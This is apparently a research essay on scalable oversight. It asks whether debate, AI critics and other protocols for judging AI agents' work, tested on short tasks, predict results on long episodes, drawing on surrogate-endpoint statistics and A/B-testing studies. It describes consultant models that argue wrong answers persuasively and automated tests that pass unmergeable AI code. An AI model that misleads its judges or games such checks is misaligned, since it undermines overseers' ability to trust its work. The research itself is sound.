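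These comparisons are imprecise, however. The 2023 experiment included 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, so its 10-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval from around zero to 20. The −2-point difference for GPT-4 has a standard error of about 6 points. The 12-point gap between the two results could be due to chance, even though the researchers collected more than 400 sessions.

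### Debates about other subjects

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, in tests that used 128 questions from each set, Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four AI models as judges.

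Comparing debate with a judge who simply answered the question gave less consistent results. Where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
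- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, also did worse.

This experiment comes closest to varying the length of the material. It included the long QuALITY stories and BoolQ, a collection of questions about short articles. Debate beat consultancy on both. That is weak evidence about length, because the two collections differ in other ways and even a QuALITY story takes no more than half an hour to read.

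Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, which fits the later experiments on programming and logic. Extra rounds might help more on a long episode, where the judge may need several questions to locate a fault, but experiments on short tasks can't show whether they do.

#### How the baseline affects the result

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) observes that debate experiments have mostly measured accuracy relative to consultancy. Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. The baseline also gets weaker as consultants improve. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger consultants persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate.

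Debate's advantage over consultancy could be larger on long tasks than on short ones even if debate works equally well on both. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with debate at either length, but a consultant can hide more in a long task, so accuracy with consultancy falls from 70% on short tasks to 60% on long ones. Debate's advantage then grows from 5 percentage points to 15 only because consultancy got worse. Reporting only the difference between the protocols would not show that the change came from consultancy.

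Which protocol looks better overall depends partly on how often the AI is right. Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. Judges then did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the AI chose the right answer, but much worse when it chose the wrong one.

Suppose, for illustration, that judges with consultancy give the correct verdict on 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and judges with debate on 85% and 50%. If a share p of the AI's answers is right, the overall accuracies are

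consultancy: 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

debate: 0.85p + 0.50(1 − p).

Judges are equally accurate with debate and consultancy when the AI is right 75% of the time. They are more accurate with consultancy when the AI is right 84% of the time (83% against 79%), and with debate when it is right half the time (68% against 58%). Because agents fail more often on long tasks, the ranking could reverse between short and long work even if judges were just as good at recognising right and wrong answers in both. A team can correct for this without grading extra long episodes if it reports accuracy on right and wrong work separately and knows roughly how often agents fail on long tasks.

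#### Newer experiments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no text that the judges couldn't see. Each judge gave an answer, read one debate and answered again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

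Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group that questioned a consultant. Comparing these changes favors debate more than comparing final accuracy does, because the debate group started 10 points lower. It finished only about 9 points higher. Based on the published percentages, there appear to have been about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which would give the final difference a standard error of nearly 8 points.

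Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helps a judge answer another question on the same topic. This is relevant to short tasks cut from an episode, where a judge might apply what they learned from one piece to the next. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the rise was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p = 1.0).

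AI judges gained less consistently from debate in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. These models knew most of the answers beforehand, so debate could correct fewer of their answers and mislead them on more. The programming and logic experiments, which also used AI judges, gave similarly mixed results. Teams often use AI judges because they are cheap, but human and AI judges responded differently both in this study and in that of Khan and colleagues, so a protocol's effect on one is a poor guide to its effect on the other.

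Results can also change when the AI being overseen is stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the AI, but all four games became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

### Training on passages and testing on whole books

OpenAI's work on summarising novels compared short and long versions of a task, although it tested a way of training a model rather than several ways of judging its work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages of about 600 tokens (about 200 passages in an average book), then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. They trained the models on example summaries that people wrote for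 the parts and on people's choices of the better of two summaries.

Labelling parts of books instead of whole books saved a great deal of time. A person took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, in total more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 labels on parts, people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

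The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, after its training data ended. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Training on only the opening of each training book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) worked about as well as training on all levels of summary. The model could therefore apply what it had learned from short pieces to much longer work.

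But the summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than the summaries of parts at any of the intermediate levels. A little over 5% of the best model's whole-book summaries scored 6 out of 7, and their average score was well below that of human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events, with no sense of what the story was about.

Part of the drop came from errors that accumulated from one level to the next, which grading the parts could not reveal. Graders compared a higher-level summary only with the summaries below it, not with the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would have matched the summary below it, so a grader would have had no reason to mark it down.

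When comparing methods, whether the same method still comes out ahead matters more than whether ratings fall, and the evidence on this is mixed. On short passages, training on people's preferences between summaries beat imitating their examples once there were enough labels. It also did better on whole books, most clearly for the larger model. The best setting for how much randomness the model used was the same for passages and books. However, the best model trained on all levels did worse on short passages than the one trained on openings, while the two did about equally well on whole books, so testing only passages would have wrongly suggested that one was better at summarizing books.

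The researchers could find this out only by doing the long grading as well. At 12 hours per reading, two readers for each of 40 books would have needed about 960 hours, nearly five times the budget of the team with 200 expert hours. The readers could rate many summaries after reading each book once, whereas an expert who grades agent runs has to read a new record for each run.

It is unclear how much of this applies to overseeing agents. The readers didn't need specialist knowledge, and the model is old. Summarising a passage is also much the same task as summarising a book, whereas one piece of an agent's run might be a database change and the whole run a research project. Success on the pieces may therefore be weaker evidence of success on the whole.

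### The same software with a different score

Short tasks are often scored automatically, so when a result fails to carry over to other settings, the cause may be the scoring rather than the length of the task. METR's study separates the two because maintainers and automated tests assessed the same software changes.

Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR then divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, the maintainers' approval rate for human-written changes, so that a model with 34% acceptance counts as having 50%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

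The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. After the adjustment, about half of the changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. In an oversight experiment that used the tests as its answer key, a judge who made the same decisions as the maintainers would be marked wrong on at least half of those changes. A critic that helped judges notice such faults would appear to make them less accurate.

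Automatic scores may also mislead about which model is better or how fast models improve, but this is less certain. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, a weakness the tests could not detect. METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt, while a human programmer would usually get to revise a change after a review.

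An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used larger tasks. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that were ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that fixing each of those would take a person 26 minutes on average.

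The human-written solutions in the earlier study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. People rejected all four of the larger changes that passed the tests, but only about half of the smaller ones that did. This is weak evidence that tests become more misleading as tasks get longer, because even if half of the larger changes were good enough, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The studies also used different models and standards. In 2025, METR's reviewers required the agent to write adequate tests and documentation, while in the later study maintainers ignored missing tests. METR says the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

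Neither study shows whether an AI critic or a debate would help people judge these changes. They do show that a team with both short and long tasks should also grade some of the short ones by hand. If tests score the short tasks and experts score the long ones, the team can't tell whether a difference in results comes from task length or from the grading method.

### More time for the same task

RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, keeps the task and the scoring the same and varies the time allowed. AI agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts gained more from additional time and did better under longer limits. Someone who saw only the results from the short limit would have wrongly concluded that the agents were also better at longer work.

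The agents of 2024 are far behind current ones, so the result doesn't show how people and AI compare today. It is also about doing the work rather than judging it. The ranking of oversight protocols could likewise change with the time available. A checklist might help a judge most when they have ten minutes, because it is quick to use, while a judge with a whole day might gain more from a debate that keeps uncovering new evidence.

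## What would show that short-task results predict long-task results

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether short-task results predict long-task results. "Predict" could mean that judges are equally accurate at both lengths, that whichever protocol works better on short tasks also works better on long episodes, or that a team can calculate how much a protocol will help on long episodes from how much it helps on short tasks.

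### Three claims and the decisions that need them

The table gives invented accuracies for three protocols on short tasks, followed by four sets of results they might have on long episodes.

| Percentage of verdicts right | Short tasks | Long: equal accuracy | Long: half the effect | Long: only the order kept | Long: order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
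| Checklist | 68 | 68 | 54 | 51 | 58 |
| AI critic | 76 | 76 | 58 | 64 | 53 |

Equal accuracy is the strongest claim, and the other two follow from it. But the protocol effects can still be predictable even if judges do worse on long episodes. In the "half the effect" column, for example, the checklist's 8 points become 4 and the critic's 16 become 8. Where only the order carries over, the critic is still the best choice, but nobody could have predicted effects of 1 and 14 points from the short tasks.

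Short tasks are good enough for screening protocols if they rank them roughly as long episodes would, so that the best protocols for long episodes survive. A team that wants to stop running long episodes needs to predict how much a protocol improves accuracy on them, because a critic that adds only one point may not be worth the money and reviewers' time. Estimating how much faulty work will get past supervisors requires predicting the accuracy itself, so accuracy must either be the same at both lengths or change in a known way.

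The order can also carry over imperfectly. If protocol effects at the two lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the better of two protocols on short tasks is also the better one on long episodes with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Suppose protocols' scores on short and long tasks are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. If one of two protocols scores higher on short tasks, it then has a 67% chance of also scoring higher on long tasks. That chance is 80% for a correlation of 0.8 and 90% for 0.95. A correlation of 0.5 might justify using short-task results to drop the worst few of ten protocols, but not to drop all except the winner.

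### Prentice's criteria

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A cancer trial that measures survival can take many years, so researchers often look for a surrogate measure, a cheaper or earlier outcome such as the time until a tumour grows again. They call the outcome they care about, in this case survival, the true endpoint.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate has to carry information about the true endpoint, and once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had must not help us predict the true endpoint any better. The treatment therefore can't affect the true endpoint except through the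 surrogate.

As an example, Prentice considers whether trials of breast cancer screening could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. "Advanced" would have to be defined broadly enough that breast cancers outside the definition hardly ever kill, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk of dying after an advanced diagnosis. A definition that meets one requirement may fail the other.

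In oversight, the criterion would require protocols that are equally accurate on short tasks to be equally accurate on long episodes. A protocol that includes a map of the agent's run could easily violate this, because the map helps only with long records.

Whether a measure qualifies also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, short tasks might be good enough for comparing two critics but not for comparing a critic with a map.

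Prentice's criteria are hard to verify, because failing to find an effect that bypasses the surrogate doesn't prove there is none. Other statisticians suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) estimated this proportion at 134% for two ovarian cancer trials, with an interval from 73% to 195%. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

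### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns irregular heartbeats. People who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomly assigned to drug or placebo only those whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, so every patient assigned had responded well by the surrogate measure. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).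 Heart rhythm disturbances, which doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which did predict death. But the drugs also harmed patients in some other way that the surrogate measure could not detect.

An AI critic could have a similar effect. Suppose judges who notice more small faults also judge long episodes better, and a critic helps judges notice more small faults. On a long episode, the critic might list 80 small faults and use up the time the judge needed to check the main conclusion. The critic would then raise accuracy on short tasks but lower it on long ones. However, CAST is famous because its surrogate failed so badly, so it doesn't show how often surrogates fail.

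### Correlation between people and correlation between effects

Short tasks can be a poor substitute for long episodes even if the judges who do well on one also do well on the other. Suppose three unaided judges are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of short tasks and on 50%, 60% and 70% of long episodes. A critic raises each judge's accuracy by 10 points on short tasks but doesn't change it on long episodes. The correlation between short and long accuracy is perfect both with and without the critic, because skilled judges do better at both lengths. But a team that ran only the short tasks would wrongly expect the critic to help on long episodes.

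Buyse and Molenberghs' approach therefore separates two kinds of association. The individual-level association concerns whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true endpoint. The trial-level association concerns whether treatments with a large effect on the surrogate also have a large effect on the true endpoint. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint in trial i, the simpler version of the trial-level measure is

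R² = Cov(a, b)² / [Var(a) × Var(b)].

In clinical trials, the trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the true endpoint that effects on the surrogate can predict. In oversight research, short-task results would be the surrogate, long-task results would be the true endpoint, and each comparison of a protocol with the baseline would take the place of a trial. One protocol gives only one pair of effects, which can't show whether the next protocol will follow the same pattern.

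Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials of two older chemotherapy combinations for ovarian cancer. Four trials were too few, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which gave them 50 units. The time until the cancer progressed looked like an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.94 between treatment effects and 0.89 between individual patients' results.

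That relation was much weaker in later trials. *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* (Paoletti, Lewsley and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 trials with 11,029 patients, including trials of newer targeted drugs. Patients whose cancer progressed later still tended to live longer, with a rank correlation of 0.885. But the R² between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was only 0.24, with an interval from 0 to 0.59.

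The R² could have been low even if the relation still held, because almost none of the 17 treatments was better than its comparison, so the effects varied little. Leaving out one trial that had ended early also raised the R² to 0.66. If none of the protocols in an oversight study worked, their effects would likewise vary too little to show whether short-task results predict long-task results.

The evidence is more favourable in colorectal cancer. In *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 66 trials and found that effects on time to progression predicted effects on survival well, and even better within most classes of treatment. Tumour shrinkage was a weak surrogate overall but stronger within one class of drugs.

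### How large a short-task gain has to be

An R² of 0.8 isn't enough for a team to decide what to do with a protocol that adds 6 points on short tasks. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical figure, the smallest effect on the surrogate (here, short-task results) that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint (long-task results). To find it, researchers draw the line relating the two effects, add 95% prediction limits, and see where the lower limit rises above zero.

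In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (2008), Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues used ten trials of early disease to estimate that a new treatment would have to reduce the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% before doctors could expect it to lengthen lives. In advanced disease the threshold was 14%, but excluding one small trial with extreme results raised it to 23% and lowered the correlation between effects from 0.99 to 0.74.

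Suppose a protocol's effect on long episodes averages 70% of its effect on short tasks, and the true long-episode effects scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 95% of protocols would then fall within 6 points of the prediction, so a team could be confident that a protocol helps on long episodes only if its predicted gain exceeded 6 points. That requires a short-task gain above 6/0.7, or 8.6 points. If the short-task estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the threshold for the measured gain rises to about 12.6 points. Debate's gains of 8 to 11 points on programming and logic tasks would not be enough.

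These figures assume that the team knows the line exactly. If it had fitted the line to only ten protocols, the prediction limits would be at least 7.3 points on either side, and the threshold would be above 10 points before allowing for error in the short-task estimate.

### Netflix's 200 A/B tests

Internet companies run thousands of A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a service. They care about effects over months or years but usually have to decide within weeks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines how well early results would have guided such decisions at Netflix. For 1,098 versions from 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation software, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. The prediction, called a surrogate index,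 was a weighted sum of early daily values of the same outcome.

The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that qualified for launch based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of the versions that qualified based on the 63-day measurement.

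Missing about a third of the good versions may be acceptable if the tests are much shorter. To find the same number of improvements, a company would need to run about 1.54 times as many two-week tests (1/0.65), and Zhang and colleagues estimate that shorter tests could at most quadruple its testing capacity. An oversight team could make the same calculation for screening protocols, provided it has enough promising ones to test.

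The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because an index that always predicted no significant effect would have been right for the roughly 79% of versions that had none over 63 days. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed a significant effect for about 13.5% of versions and the longer measurement for about 21%, so they must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions and agreed on at most 92.5%.

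Netflix's task was also easier than predicting long-episode results from short tasks, because its two measurements covered the same people and the same kind of behaviour, and the first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average. Even an earlier measurement of the same thing can be a poor predictor of a later one. In a trial of a treatment for an eye disease, Buyse and Molenberghs' method gave an R² of only 0.69 between effects on vision at six months and at a year, which they considered too low to rely on.

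Experience at other companies is mostly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign over time. The exceptions tend to involve particular kinds of change, including changes to content quality. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the service at first but more after a year. A protocol that takes effort to learn might similarly lower accuracy on ten-minute tasks and raise it on day-long ones.

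### A validation study for oversight protocols

A study of this kind for oversight would need many protocols, each tested at both lengths. For example, it could test 14, including critics, debates, checklists and maps of the agent's run, with unaided review as the baseline. The set should include some protocols that researchers expect to be useless, because the colorectal cancer results suggest that a relation is easier to establish when the effects vary widely. The team would use ten protocols to estimate the relation between short and long effects and the other four to test it. Those four should include a whole family, such as every form of debate, because predicting the effect of one more critic from several similar critics would be a much easier test.

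The short tasks and long episodes should cover the same kinds of work, such as software maintenance, data analysis and literature reviews, and come from the same AI agents. Experts should grade both, and both should contain the same share of sound work, because a difference in grading or in that share could look like an effect of length. Adding some two-hour tasks would show whether effects change steadily as tasks get longer. The team could also measure the agents' horizon residual on each kind of work, to see whether the gap between short-task and long-episode results is larger where early mistakes do more damage.

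It would be tempting to save money by cutting the short tasks from the same episodes that experts grade in full. But if those episodes happened to suit the critic, the critic would look good at both lengths for the same accidental reason. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) expresses the problem in a formula for repeated experiments:

observed covariance of effects = true covariance + average covariance of the sampling errors.

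Bibaut (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, warns that the resulting bias can be large when true effects are weak, even with many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe how randomly reshuffling who received which version removes any real effects but leaves the estimated effects on two related outcomes strongly correlated. The team can avoid this bias by taking its short tasks from other runs, or by randomly splitting the episodes into two halves and estimating short-task effects from one half and long-episode effects from the other.

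After testing the held-out protocols on short tasks, the team would publish a predicted long-episode effect for each, with an interval, before running any of them on long episodes. It would set its standard for success in advance too. Paoletti and colleagues required a trial-level correlation above 0.8, with an interval that excluded 0.6. They call the threshold arbitrary, but setting it beforehand stopped them from choosing one to suit the results. They also left out each trial in turn to see how well the others predicted it, and compared their predictions with the published results of 16 more trials.

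The team also needs to compare its predictions with a simple baseline, such as assuming that every held-out protocol will have the average long-episode effect of the first ten. If the predictions from short-task results are no more accurate than this baseline, the short tasks have added no predictive value, even if the fitted line looks plausible.

A team that only wants to choose protocols could judge the short tasks by the choices they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) did this with 123 past tests at Netflix, estimating how much the company would have gained from launching whatever scored best on each candidate metric. An oversight team could similarly estimate how much accuracy it would lose on long episodes by picking the protocol that does best on short tasks instead of the one that does best on long episodes. If the top few protocols are about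 equally good, that loss may be small even when short-task and long-task results are only modestly correlated.

### What the study would cost

Random error makes a real relation look weaker. Let ρ be the true correlation between short and long effects, τ the standard deviation of the true effects, and s and l the standard errors of the short and long estimates. If τ is the same at both lengths and the errors are independent, the correlation the team should expect to see is about

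ρ × √[τ²/(τ² + s²)] × √[τ²/(τ² + l²)].

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points across protocols. Six hundred short tasks give a standard error of 2 points, and 25 long episodes give one of 10. Even if the true short-task and long-task effects are perfectly correlated, measurement noise lowers the expected correlation to 0.93 × 0.45, or about 0.42. With ten protocols, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.83, so the team could not tell a perfect relation from none.

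The situation is somewhat better if all the protocols share the same episodes and the same baseline. Chance error in the baseline then shifts every protocol's measured effect by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. If any two protocols differ by as much as each differs from the baseline, half of the error variance comes from this shared shift. The last column of the table accounts for this.

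| Long episodes | Expert hours, including 200 for short tasks | Standard error on long episodes, points | Expected correlation if the relation is perfect | The same, with a shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 3,400 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1,600 | 13,000 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The team can correct for random error by dividing the observed correlation by the correlation they would expect to observe if the true relation were perfect. But this widens the interval around the estimate by the same factor, so it can't replace additional episodes. Double sampling could reduce the expert hours needed if quick checks of long episodes turned out to be reliable.

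More episodes don't make up for having few protocols. If the team observes a correlation of 0.8 across ten protocols, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 20 protocols it would run from 0.55 to 0.92, and with 30 from 0.62 to 0.90. Extra protocols need no more expert time, but they need a lot of judging. If judging takes two hours per episode, testing 14 protocols and the baseline on 400 episodes each would take 12,000 hours of judges' time. The 400 agent runs would cost $400,000 at $1,000 each.

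If the study succeeded, later experiments could need much less expert time. With the relation from the threshold example, 200 hours of short tasks would predict a new protocol's effect on long episodes with a typical error of about 3.3 points. Measuring the effect directly with the same typical error would take about 230 long episodes, or more than 1,800 expert hours.

However, the team would already have 400 graded long episodes and could test any new protocol on them without more expert time. Until agents changed enough to make those episodes out of date, the relation between short-task and long-task results would mostly save judges' time. It would save experts' time mainly after that, when it would also be least trustworthy.

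A smaller study could still be worthwhile. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning a surrogate from experiments takes many long experiments, but even a few are valuable for checking an existing surrogate. Twenty-five long episodes are too few to establish a relation between protocol effects on short and long tasks, but they could reveal that a prediction is wrong by 20 points or more.

### Results that would count against prediction

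A reversal of rank between short tasks and long episodes is the most obvious bad sign, but some reversals will appear by chance. With 25 long episodes and the standard errors above, about three in ten pairs of protocols would appear to swap places even if the true order were the same at both lengths. A reversal is convincing only if one protocol is clearly better on short tasks and clearly worse on long episodes. Microsoft researchers, whom Sigerson and colleagues cite, looked for such reversals between the earlier and later results of their experiments and found none. Fourteen protocols make 91 pairs, enough that even a clear reversal could arise by chance, so an oversight team should also repeat any reversal it finds on new episodes.

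A gap between short-task and long-task results that grows steadily with task length does less harm if it affects all protocols in the same way. Suppose a critic adds 12 points on 20-minute tasks, 9 on two-hour tasks and 4 on eight-hour episodes. If every protocol loses two-thirds of its effect by eight hours, short-task results still predict both the order and the size of effects at that length. They would not justify a prediction for a week's work, where the effect might be zero or negative. But if a map of the run adds 0, 3 and 8 points at the same lengths, it overtakes the critic between two and eight hours, and a team that stopped testing at two hours would choose the worse protocol for eight-hour episodes.

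The relation between short-task and long-task results might also depend on a single protocol, as the result for advanced colorectal cancer depended on one trial. If one critic does far better than every other protocol on both short and long tasks, and the others show no pattern, the correlation can be high without helping anyone choose among them. If short tasks predict long-task results for new critics but not for debates, the team should use short tasks only to compare critics.

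Any of these results could occur even if individual judges' short and long scores were highly correlated. Conversely, judges might be much less accurate on long episodes, which would refute the claim of equal accuracy, even though the protocols kept the same order and their effects shrank by a predictable proportion.

### Why the relation may not last

Even a successful study would establish the relation only for the agents, critics and tasks it used. Buyse and colleagues raised this problem about their colorectal cancer thresholds, because newer drugs worked differently from the chemotherapy in the trials they analysed. Later AI models may likewise make different mistakes from today's. Short tasks may predict a critic's effect well if today's agents mostly fail on long tasks through errors that the critic can point to in one line of code. If later agents rarely make such errors but still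 choose the wrong approach to a project, those tasks would measure a skill that matters less.

The critics will change as well, partly in response to the tests. Participants in the workshop on A/B tests gave an example of metric gaming. A company might find that users' activity after 7 days predicts their activity after 60, and then send them a notification every 7 days. The 7-day figure would rise, but it would no longer predict the 60-day figure in the same way. Developers who tune their critics to short tasks could likewise make short-task results stop predicting long-task results.

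According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms also usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. This leaves little evidence about whether a surrogate works for such changes. An oversight team similarly lacks evidence about rejected protocols if it runs long episodes only with the protocols that did best on short tasks. To keep the relation between short-task and long-task results up to date, it would have to test some rejected protocols as well, and grade new episodes whenever the agents or critics change substantially.
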